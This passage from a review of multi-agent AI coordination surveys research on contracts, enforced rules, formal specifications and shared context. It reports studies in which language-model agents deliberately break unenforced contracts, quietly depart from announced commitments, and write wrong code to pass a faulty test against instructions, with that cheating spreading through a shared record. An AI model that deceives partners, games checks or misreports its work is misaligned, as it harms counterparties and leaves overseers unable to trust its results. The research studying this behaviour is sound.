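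A contract can also specify which parts of the code each agent will change. In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), agents declare their edits in advance, and a program lets them work in parallel only if the declarations are compatible. On six pairs of features from CooperBench, the strict version of this system succeeded on all six, but only by making the agents work one after the other every time. A control group that always worked in sequence succeeded on four pairs, a more flexible version of the system on three, and unrestricted parallel work on two. Nikolaev warns that six pairs are too few for a comparison.

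*Relic* comes closest to a fair test of rules written in prose against rules that are enforced. Du and colleagues let teams of agents work on software projects and propose rules whenever a problem kept recurring. One rule requires that, before anyone approves a change to a public interface, someone compare it with the written specification and provide up-to-date test results. The researchers then gave a fixed set of rules to new teams, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, that had no memory of the earlier work. Each condition had 30 runs.

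| What the new teams received | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| no rules | 25.4% |
| the rules as text | 34.6% |
| the same text, and software that enforced the rules | 41.2% |

Here the two groups with rules had the same rules. Writing the rules down added about 9 points, and enforcing them added another 6.5 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6), so the true benefit of enforcement could be negligible or quite large. In a separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, teams developed their own rules as they worked. When the software enforced these rules, teams completed 22.2% of the required groups of tests, compared with 15.0% when the rules were only text. This agrees with the main result, although the two groups may have written different rules.

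The software enforced the rules by checking whether agents followed them and by using them to decide which action an agent should take next and who was responsible for it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better scheduling. The rules mostly concerned how the teams worked, such as when to review and test a change, so the results provide little evidence on whether agents would benefit from formal clauses on what the code must do, such as the invariant for customer records.

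Some of the teams' gain may also have come from more careful testing rather than better coordination. Du and colleagues attached a similar set of enforced rules to a single agent, which had no partner to coordinate with, and its average score on a different benchmark rose from 64.2% to 70.9%. The software blocked the agent 40 times, in 26 cases because it had changed its code without testing it again.

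On CooperBench, pairs using the full Relic system succeeded on 28 of 47 tasks, compared with 13 for ordinary pairs and 26 for a single agent on the same model. Relic made up for the loss in performance from splitting the work between two agents, but it also added peer review and a shared main version of the code, so the improvement can't be attributed to the enforced rules alone.

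## Experiments with agents that have separate interests

In the software experiments, all the agents had the same goal, which was a program that passed its tests. Agents that work for different owners often have different goals. A customer's agent and a supplier's agent may agree on what every clause of their contract means, but one may still profit from breaking it. Better definitions or more shared context would not help, because the agents already agree on what the contract requires.

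### Contracts that agents understood and broke

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents break contracts that nobody enforces. In their simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier such as a caterer deal over eleven weeks that alternate between payment and production. The researchers supplied 180 ready-made contracts to separate the agents' conduct from their skill at bargaining. They paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol with a program that keeps its side of the contract until the other party breaks it, then stops dealing.

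As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived. By then the supplier had nothing left to withhold in return. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 366 points on average, compared with 344 for a program that followed the contract. As suppliers, the three models broke the contract first in 16% to 42% of games.

Misunderstanding explains little of the contract-breaking. With help from a language model, the researchers classified 93.6% of the customers' violations as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. The models also broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones.

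The researchers prompted the agents only to maximize their own results. When they also told the agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, violations fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but the agents earned less. Such an instruction mainly benefits the other party, who cannot see whether the agent's owner included it.

Agents may also break their word without acknowledging it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models games in which players announce an action publicly and then choose one in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without acknowledging this in their reasoning. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make.

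The rate also depends heavily on the game. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), a GPT model played a public goods game, in which players pay into a fund that benefits everyone. It broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the tenth. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, it broke at least 90% in every round.

### A payment that changes the best choice

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose agents A and B have agreed to exchange data. Each can send good data (cooperate) or worthless data (defect), and must choose before seeing what the other sends. A's points come first in each cell.

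| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. In the stag hunt, messages were enough because an agent that expects the others to join does best by joining too. Here, an agent that believes its partner's promise to cooperate gains 2 points by breaking its own, compared with 1 point if it expects its partner to defect.

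Now suppose the agents sign a binding contract under which an agent that defects alone pays the other 3 points.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 3 points by cooperating, whatever B does, and only 2 or 1 by defecting. The payment has to be more than 2 points because an agent otherwise gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. With a payment of 1.5, defecting against a cooperator would still earn 3.5 points, more than the 3 from cooperating.

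If both agents cooperate, neither pays. The contract works because each agent expects to pay if it alone defects, so somebody must be able to tell good data from worthless data and collect the points. Proof-Carrying Contracts handles collection by having a third party hold the money from the start.

### When such contracts are sure to work

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to agents that learn by trial and error, each trying to increase its own reward. Before the agents start, one of them proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents under stated conditions. The contract takes effect only if the others accept it.

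Their main theorem is that, with contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest total reward they could achieve together. In such an equilibrium, no agent could do better at any point in the game by changing only its own strategy.

This is because the proposer can keep most of what the contract adds, so it gains by making the total as large as possible. In the data exchange, A could propose that B pay it 1.9 points if both cooperate, and that a lone defector pay 5. Each agent still does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. B gets 1.1 points, slightly more than the 1 point it would get without a contract, so it accepts, and A gets 4.9. The total is still 6 points, the same as when each got 3, so the theorem guarantees efficiency but not a fair split.

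The theorem requires that agents can observe everything relevant, that the range of possible contracts is wide enough, and that only one agent makes proposals. If the agents in the example could agree only on payments of up to 1 point, no contract would stop them from defecting. For agents that see only part of their environment, Haupt and colleagues prove only that a wider range of contracts leads to a higher total reward.

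A wider range of contracts also takes longer to explore, because the agents must learn what each one is worth to them. The researchers therefore had agents practice under many contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. In five games with two to eight agents, including simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, agents with contracts achieved more in total than agents without them.

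Later work addresses some of the remaining problems. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for contracts that are feasible and perform well. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) deals with the unfair split. In the experiments, the party offering the contracts learns terms that even out the agents' results without lowering overall performance.

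*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts of this kind with six language models, which proposed and voted on the contracts. Without a contract or any other aid, all the models defected in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. *CoopEval* compared contracts with three alternatives: playing repeatedly with the same partner, seeing a new partner's record, and handing the decision to a mediator. The mediator follows a published plan, such as cooperating only if both players have delegated to it. Contracts and mediation worked best.

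Whether payments produce cooperation also depends on how agents agree to them. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that payments can fail to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player promises them without the other's consent. Agents must also be able to judge what a contract is worth to them. When the models in ContractSim negotiated their own contracts, about 15% of the agreements did not benefit both sides.

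### Contracts as code and contracts as conversation

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that agents in much of the earlier work bargained only over a number in a fixed contract. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, agents negotiate the terms in conversation, and the researchers vary how the agreement is recorded.

Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. The start and the goal are green, and half of the other squares are red and half are blue. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of its color. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue ones, and each also has two green ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. Both players are prompted to care only about their own score.

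In the main version of the game, players cannot swap chips. They can only promise to spend chips on some of each other's later moves, and they can break those promises. Suppose two players, Red and Blue, each need two of the other's chips for a path of six moves. If both keep their promises, each spends six chips and scores 70. If Blue spends two chips on Red's moves and Red then breaks its promise, Red spends only four chips and scores 80, while Blue is stuck and scores 0.

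Before the first move, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract.

- **Programmatic trading contract.** The players agree on which squares each will pay for. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns their conversation into a structured list, which both must accept. Software then transfers the chip whenever a player makes a listed move.
- **Natural-language trading contract.** The players negotiate in the same way, but nobody writes a list. The judge reads the whole conversation at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move. If it does, software transfers the chip.
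- **Points contract.** A player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal, much like the reward transfers of Haupt and colleagues.

Software enforces both kinds of trading contract, so comparing them shows the effect of how the agreement is written and read, not of enforcement.

Six models, all from 2025, played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. On 20 boards each player could finish alone, on another 20 each needed the other's help, and on the remaining 40 only Blue needed help. On the boards where each needed the other's help, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a programmatic trading contract and 46% with a natural-language one. The next table shows how often both players finished across all 80 boards.

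| Model | No contract | Programmatic trading | Natural-language trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 76% | 55% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44% | 80% | 65% |
| Llama Scout | 71% | 69% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama Maverick | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| average | 60% | 79% | 57% |

The programmatic contract greatly helped the three models that did worst without one and made little difference to the others. The natural-language contract also helped those three, though Qwen-3-30B only slightly, and it hurt the three that did well without a contract. Most models played each board only once per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. With points contracts, both players finished in 62% of games, hardly more than without a contract.

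Wyse and colleagues also tested a version in which players swap chips immediately, so they do not have to trust promises about later moves. In this version, the programmatic trading contract raised the share of games in which both players finished from 65% to 71%, a much smaller gain than in the main version. This fits the idea that the contract helps mainly by making promises binding.

### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

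Wyse and colleagues attribute the 46% to what the agents did after agreeing on a contract. On the boards where each player needed two of the other's chips, both kinds of trading contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so most pairs needed further deals to reach the goal. Pairs with a programmatic contract proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4, while pairs with a natural-language contract proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7.

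When agents declined a further deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason in 94% of cases under natural-language contracts and 74% under programmatic ones. They apparently relied on an agreement that was not enough to get them to the goal. Such a gap may be easier to notice in a short list of squares than in a long exchange of offers and counteroffers.

The judge may also have caused some failures by wrongly rejecting moves that the agreement covered, which could leave a player stuck. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among 1,155 moves that the judge approved under natural-language contracts, but this check did not measure wrongful rejections.

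The agents with programmatic contracts also had an advantage unrelated to formality, since they saw a summary of the terms and had to confirm it. A fairer comparison would give the other agents a plain-English summary to confirm. The experiment supports putting the final terms in one clear statement, but it does not show that the statement has to be formal. The natural-language results were also less stable. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 five times per board instead of once, its success rate changed by 10 percentage points with natural-language contracts and by about 3 or less with programmatic ones.

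### Who gains from a contract

On the 40 boards where only Blue needed help, the programmatic trading contract raised Blue's average score by 68%, but Red's did not change significantly, even though Red opened the negotiation and had the stronger position. This differs from the theorem of Haupt and colleagues, in which the proposer takes most of the gain.

Red could have asked for more, since it loses only 5 points for each chip it gives away and Blue scores nothing without help. But in 49% of cases on these boards, the agents agreed that each would supply chips for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that a contract in Red's favor is hard to find because Red has to work out the terms and the new path they would open up at the same time.

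Points contracts make it easier to set a price. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red asked for 20 points for one red chip and settled for 18, a net gain of 13 points after giving up the chip. Red also bargained better when the players could see each other's position and chips, which showed Red how much Blue depended on it. With GPT-4.1, Red gained a net 12.9 points on average with this information and 5.1 without it.

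Even so, both players did better than they could have alone on only 10% of these boards with points contracts, 9% with natural-language trading contracts, 6% with programmatic ones, and none without a contract. An agent that could manage alone would therefore have had little reason to sign most of these contracts.

### Reliable and unreliable partners

Agents that play against copies of themselves always face a partner as reliable as they are. To test mixed pairs, Wyse and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen-3-30B on the boards where each player needs the other. In the games without a contract, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, while Qwen kept 6 of 133. The table shows average scores. Each model moved first in half of the games.

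| Pair | Player | No contract | Programmatic trading | Natural-language trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku | GPT-4.1 | 70 | 60 | 42 |
| | Haiku | 62 | 60 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen | GPT-4.1 | 2 | 51 | 24 |
| | Qwen | 30 | 56 | 37 |

When paired with Qwen, GPT-4.1 scored almost nothing unless a contract bound them both. The contract also raised Qwen's score, because Qwen's refusal to cooperate had often kept Qwen itself from finishing. With Haiku, the programmatic contract lowered the combined score from about 132 to 120 points, and most of the loss was GPT-4.1's. Part of GPT-4.1's higher score without a contract may have come from taking advantage of Haiku, since it broke 28 of its 109 promises to Haiku. A binding contract thus helped most with a partner that did not keep its word, and strangers do not know in advance whether they have such a partner.

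### A world small enough to list

CT-Bench makes formal contracts unusually easy to write. The board has 16 squares, so a contract only has to specify who pays for which square and with which color. The researchers could generate all 3,432 possible boards and calculate each player's best path, and they included these paths in the agents' prompts. The game has no events like hotel cancellations or price changes, so the players never face the unforeseen situations that make most contracts incomplete. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that programmatic contracts may do worse where people cannot foresee every outcome.

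The judge's drafting is also easier here than elsewhere because both players can compare its list with the board, square by square. In a sample negotiation, Red offered to give a red chip for a blue square, and Blue noticed the mistake. But Blue also falsely claimed that it could finish alone, and Red accepted the claim. A judge that faithfully records the agreed terms does not correct false beliefs behind them. Wyse and colleagues report the judge's accuracy in applying natural-language contracts but not in drafting formal ones.

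ContractSim provides some evidence from a less predictable setting, where ingredient prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. Its agents rarely wrote clauses for such events unless the prompt encouraged them to. When they did, the clauses had little effect on how complete the contracts were or how likely the parties were to be able to fulfil their contracts.

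## When the contract is wrong or goes unchecked

Most contracts are harder to check against what people want than the short lists of squares in CT-Bench. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the contract requires only that the output be in increasing order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program could satisfy this contract by always returning an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The contract should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

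The contract for *add* had a similar gap, and such gaps are the main objection to formal contracts. The objection matters more if contracts are often wrong, and language models now write many of them.

### How often models write the right specification

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) gave models 189 programming tasks described in English and had them write preconditions and postconditions in Lean. It used proofs and tests to check whether each specification was sound (accepting nothing a reference specification rejects) and complete (accepting everything the reference accepts). OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 52.3%. *CLEVER* (2025) set a stricter test on 161 tasks, requiring models to prove their specifications equivalent to a hidden reference.

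Newer models have surpassed these results. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agent systems on CLEVER in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. The best, built on Claude Opus 4.6, matched the reference on 67 tasks over several runs, compared with 3 in the original study. Most of the remaining mismatches were due to the references. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 references arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Another 13 tasks allowed more than one reasonable reading. The agents judged that Opus wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of the tasks, and the researchers inspected those judgments.

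People had written the faulty reference specifications, and 48 of the 80 contained slips in notation. A common slip was writing "and" where the author meant "if". For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" becomes "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest element", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. Proofs often failed to expose such mistakes, and Opus proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications.

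Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean, which can check that a translation is well formed but not that it means the same as the original. An agent running on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed translations of 87.2% of the statements, but two judge models accepted only 57.7%, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. One original statement says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent used the inverse symbol from Lean's mathematical library correctly but overlooked that the library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation without containing the identity, so the translated statement is false.

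Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 under the same conditions. A further review attributed only 4 of the two models' 54 rejections to translation errors, and most of the others to the judge or to flawed source statements. Nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted, so the models' full error rate is unknown.

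A textbook theorem is already precise, which makes it easier to translate than most instructions to an agent. When a model writes a specification for a program, it may also infer the intended behavior from the code, including its mistakes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 903 faulty C programs with descriptions of what each should do, without mentioning the faults. A faithful specification should make such a program fail verification. Only about a quarter of the programs received one, and GPT-5.5 did barely better than two other models. The models ran without extended reasoning, and the researchers could not classify 42% of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications, so its true rate may be higher. But 33 of its specifications let a faulty program pass, and 27 of those had copied the program's mistake. An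 agent that writes its code first risks copying mistakes into its contract in the same way.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that a verifier had accepted, for which models had written both the code and the contracts. One contract, for a program that returns the shortest list in a collection, specified the length of the result but did not require the result to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9]. Only 42.3% of the contracts passed three further checks. That figure overstates the problem, since many contracts failed only because software could not prove them equivalent to a reference. About 24% had a more definite fault, usually shown by a counterexample. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o.

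### Contracts that nothing can break

Suppose a shop tells its refund agent, "For delivered and returned orders, never refund more than the price." A model translates this sentence as follows.

```
assumption   order.status = delivered  ∧  order.status = returned
guarantee    refund ≤ order.price
```

The English "and" in the assumption should have been translated as "or". As written, the assumption requires an order to have more than one status at once, which is impossible. The guarantee only has to hold when the assumption does, so the agent could refund 10,000 EUR for a 20 EUR order without breaking the contract. Logicians call this satisfying the contract vacuously. A proof of compliance would be correct and very short, because it would only have to show that the assumption never holds.

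A program can test for an empty contract before anyone signs it. In VerusEval, the verifier tries to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. If it proves either, the contract is empty. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) uses a similar check so that its proofs about program updates do not rest on an impossible precondition. Another test is to supply a case that the contract should reject, such as a 30 EUR refund on a delivered order priced at 20 EUR, which the faulty contract accepts.

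The idea comes from model checking, in which software examines every possible behavior of a system. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with a 2001 method for detecting formulas that pass only because their condition never occurs. Commercial model checkers now routinely include such tests. According to *Bounded Loops*, nothing equivalent exists for the handwritten checks that most agents' work has to pass.

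Completely empty contracts seem to be rare. The tests in VerusEval flagged 104 of the 7,081 as empty, far fewer than were too weak. A contract can also be impossible to satisfy, like the one about the largest element of an empty list, which can make comparisons misleading. CLEVER's test treats any two unsatisfiable specifications as equivalent, and Opus proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a program that meets each specification. The Airlock's rule that a tool's model must allow at least one state serves a similar purpose.

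### Three engineering failures

The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost even though the agreement between its teams was correct. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required thruster data in newton-seconds, but a program on the ground delivered it in pound-seconds. The navigation software therefore underestimated the effect of each thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. The team had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometers above Mars at its closest point, but it came within about 57 kilometers, and it could not survive below 80.

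The document already specified the unit, so a better definition would not have helped. Checking the file format would not have helped either. Format errors kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months, but after the engineers fixed them, the files were well formed and still wrong. An end-to-end test of the ground software could have exposed the error, but the board found no sign that anyone had run one. The spacecraft also calculated its own velocity changes in the right units and sent them to Earth. The board thought that comparing these figures with tracking data early on might have revealed the problem.

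Shared understanding nearly saved the mission. Within about a week of starting to use the files, the navigators had signs that the numbers were off. But they pursued the matter by email instead of filing a formal report, and they did not know that the spacecraft was sending its own figures. They had assumed it was much like an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor.

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed about 40 seconds into its first flight, in June 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to convert a number called the horizontal bias into a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. The number was too large, and the resulting error shut down the onboard computers. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected because their analysis showed that such a large value could not occur. That was true for Ariane 4's trajectory but not for Ariane 5's.

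Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane*, blamed the Ariane 5 crash on reusing code without a precise specification. The limit on horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a mission document but not in the code. They proposed the precondition *horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias* and argued that it would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because any competent quality team would have checked that every call satisfied it. They expected less from a check during the flight, because the engineers would probably have switched it off to save computing time. If left on, the check would also have raised an error, and an unhandled error had crashed the system in the first place.

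Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that the engineers might not have written the precondition, because they considered such values improbable. The proposed version also had no lower limit, so it would have accepted a large negative number that caused the same failure. (He also objected that the input had the wrong type, but the version printed in *Computer* has the right one.) His most damaging objection was that the specification given to the guidance system's supplier deliberately omitted Ariane 5's flight profile, so the supplier's reviewers could not have calculated whether the precondition would hold. Garlington thought a test of the whole system would have exposed the fault without any contract.

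Jézéquel answered that the paper had been much less ambitious than Garlington suggested. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) considered Jézéquel and Meyer's argument fundamentally mistaken and Garlington's critique broadly correct, but he reached a conclusion closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's by a different route. Garlington's point about the flight profile shows that somebody also had to write down what the new rocket would do and compare it with the written assumption. Written assumptions can still be useful, but a precondition in the code would have supplied only one side of that comparison.

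**The DAO** was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain and raised about $150 million in 2016. Under its terms, the code overrode any description of it. When a member withdrew, the code paid out the member's share before setting the balance to zero. In June 2016, an attacker wrote a program that requested another payout each time it received one, before the balance had changed. The computers running the fund's code executed it exactly as written, and the attacker moved about a third of the fund's money.

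Better definitions of the terms would have helped little, because the fault was in the order of two steps. Testing the code against the invariant that no member's total payouts may exceed that member's share, or trying to prove that the code satisfied it, would have exposed the fault. The participants' shared understanding was clear enough, but it had no force under the terms. Most of the Ethereum community eventually acted on that understanding and adopted a software change that returned the money. A minority refused and continued the original blockchain as Ethereum Classic.

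### When a check accepts a cheat

A weak check can also change how other agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or write code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass. The instructions forbade the last option, and only 7% of agents working alone took it.

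The agents had a written rule against cheating, but the check on their code rewarded it. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents also cheated without seeing an example. Of 68 agents that worked alone with an empty record and were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions lacked that sentence. Some agents gave the acceptance as their reason for cheating.

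The shared record usually helps agents coordinate, but here it also spread cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations: agents take acceptance as permission, and the record shows them a method that works. The second would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, so it is important to repair the check before its verdicts enter the record.

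The effect varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The rates do not apply directly to other work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is to test the specification itself on examples. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor. Its specification only ruled out pairs in which both numbers are even, so it accepted pairs such as 3 and 6. Testing it on one such pair, marked as invalid, would have exposed the error. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) also found that adding tests that should fail helped catch faulty contracts.

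VerusEval measured how much such tests catch by making 943 changes to correct contracts. Its examples, about 15 per task, exposed 82% of the changes but none of the 72 that made a postcondition too strict. Such tests also need a correct answer for each example. In VerusEval, the answers depended on reference contracts, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of those contracts.

A second safeguard is to give the contract to a reader who does not know what it is supposed to mean. A reader who knows that the contract is about sorting may not notice that it would accept an empty list. In claimcheck, one model translates the contract into English without seeing the original request, and another compares the translation with the request. The average of the method's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful specifications was 88% to 93%, depending on the formal language. That was 4 to 6 percentage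 points better than one model that saw both texts and had the same advice, but it took one extra model call. In a variant that also showed the second model the contract, the advantage disappeared when that model was strong.

Drafting a contract several times independently can reveal that the request is ambiguous. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) generates several candidates and selects one, with a success rate of 89.7% for the better of two open models. But the drafts do not show which reading the client meant. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of CLEVER's tasks, matches on the 80 tasks with sound references rose only from 61 to 65. Drafts from the same model may also share a mistake, as agents often did in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments.

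The client should choose between readings. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and recommends asking through light interaction and tests. Answering a question about a concrete case, such as whether a rate limiter should allow requests that count as zero toward the limit, takes less time than reading formulas. A person's approval of the formulas is also less reliable than it may seem. People had written and checked CLEVER's references, and in one audit in *Beyond Compilation*, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of the translations.

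A company can carefully review templates for common clauses, such as spending limits and deadlines, once and then reuse them across contracts, much as it can reuse the model of a payment tool. This makes sense for agreements that recur often, but every template has assumptions. A spending limit written for purchases that settle at once would be wrong for hotel bookings with pending charges. Somebody has to check the template's assumptions against each new use, which nobody did when Ariane 4's software was reused in Ariane 5.

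## What deployed agent teams rely on

Organizations that run agent teams have reported which designs they kept after trying others. Few of these reports include a control group, so they are better evidence that a design can work than of why it works. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has explained at length why it relies on shared context.

### One agent writes, others advise

In 2025, Yan illustrated the problem with an agent that splits the task "build a Flappy Bird clone" between two helpers. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. Giving both helpers the original task would prevent some of these errors, but they might still choose clashing visual styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan says this happens because "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that draws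 a pixelated bird has chosen a style without stating it, so its partner can learn of the choice only from the record of its actions.

Yan therefore recommended that agents share full action histories instead of individual messages, and that a single agent do all the work in sequence by default. When the history grows too long, another model can condense it into key decisions and events, though Yan warned that this is hard to get right. A written agreement on style would also have saved the game, but only if somebody had foreseen that style would matter.

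By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents on one task. Yan reported that the designs that worked best had one agent write the code while others gave advice. For example, a review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best if it has not seen the coding agent's context. Without the instructions, it has to reason from the code and may question things the coding agent accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. Models also make worse decisions as their context grows, so a fresh reviewer has an advantage over a coding agent that has been working for hours. The coding agent then uses its fuller context to decide which findings to act on.

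This revises the advice to share everything, because shared context helps agents produce compatible work but can weaken a check that should be independent. But Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the author's context, and the number of bugs found does not show how many both agents missed. They could miss many if they run on the same model, since copies of a model often make the same mistakes.

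In another design, a cheap model writes the code and consults a stronger one when it needs help. Cognition's own small model was too weak, because it did not ask at the right times or about the right things. The arrangement worked better between leading models from different companies. Cognition also lets a manager agent divide large tasks among several helpers, but the helpers shared discoveries with one another only after extra work by the engineers. Yan considers networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

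### Shared notes that a model has checked

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao and Mirhoseini, 2026) compares ways for agents to share context. In the paper's system, DeLM, agents take tasks from a common queue and write short notes into a common record. Each note has a label, such as FACT or FAIL, and refers to more detailed evidence that other agents can open. Before a note enters the record, a language model checks it against that evidence. On one legal question, the model rejected a note saying a court had cut punitive damages from $3 billion to $1 billion, because the cited summary gave no amounts.

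The closest comparison to DeLM is a centralized system that used the same software but passed all information through a main agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, DeLM with Gemini 3 Flash had an average success rate of 65.7%, compared with 56.4% for the centralized system, and DeLM cost about half as much. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the difference in success rate was only 2.8 percentage points.

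A main agent can lose information from its helpers. In one failed run, a helper discovered that combining several database filters into one would give wrong search results. The main agent reworded this warning as a tradeoff and reopened the question, and the repair failed. In DeLM, a similar warning stayed in the record as written, and another agent found a solution that respected it. The lasting record thus gave the agents one benefit of a contract, although it was written in ordinary prose.

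Mao and Mirhoseini also tested the check on 125 questions that require reading several long documents. With GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 55.2% when notes entered the record unchecked. The difference is about six questions, so its exact size is uncertain. The check also establishes only that the evidence supports a note, so a note based on incorrect evidence can still pass.

Prose notes worked less well for exact counting. On a benchmark that requires it, DeLM scored 53.3%, while a system whose agents write programs to process the data scored 56.0%. A combination of the two scored 64.0%.

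*Beyond Text-Passing* proposes a more formal shared record, made up of a typed state with invariants, a graph of what caused what, and a common budget. A store of customer records built this way could reject a record that an agent filed under the wrong ID, which a DeLM label cannot do. The proposal is a blueprint and reports no results.

### What sharing costs

Sharing can save money when it prevents duplicate work. DeLM's notes cut the cost of one repair from $0.399 to $0.125. But sending everything to every agent quickly becomes expensive. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the example of five agents that each receive an 8,192-token planning document at each of 50 steps.

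```
5 agents × 50 steps × 8,192 tokens = 2,048,000 tokens
```

Most of these tokens repeat text that has not changed. Parakhin's remedy comes from computer processors, which keep local copies of shared data. When one agent changes the document, the system marks the other agents' copies as out of date, and those agents fetch the new version only when they need it. If the document changes five times, each agent fetches it at most six times, for a total of 245,760 tokens across all five agents. In simulations, such schemes saved 84% to 95% of the tokens, depending on how often documents changed. The saving depends on agents fetching documents on demand, because a document that stays in an agent's prompt counts toward every call.

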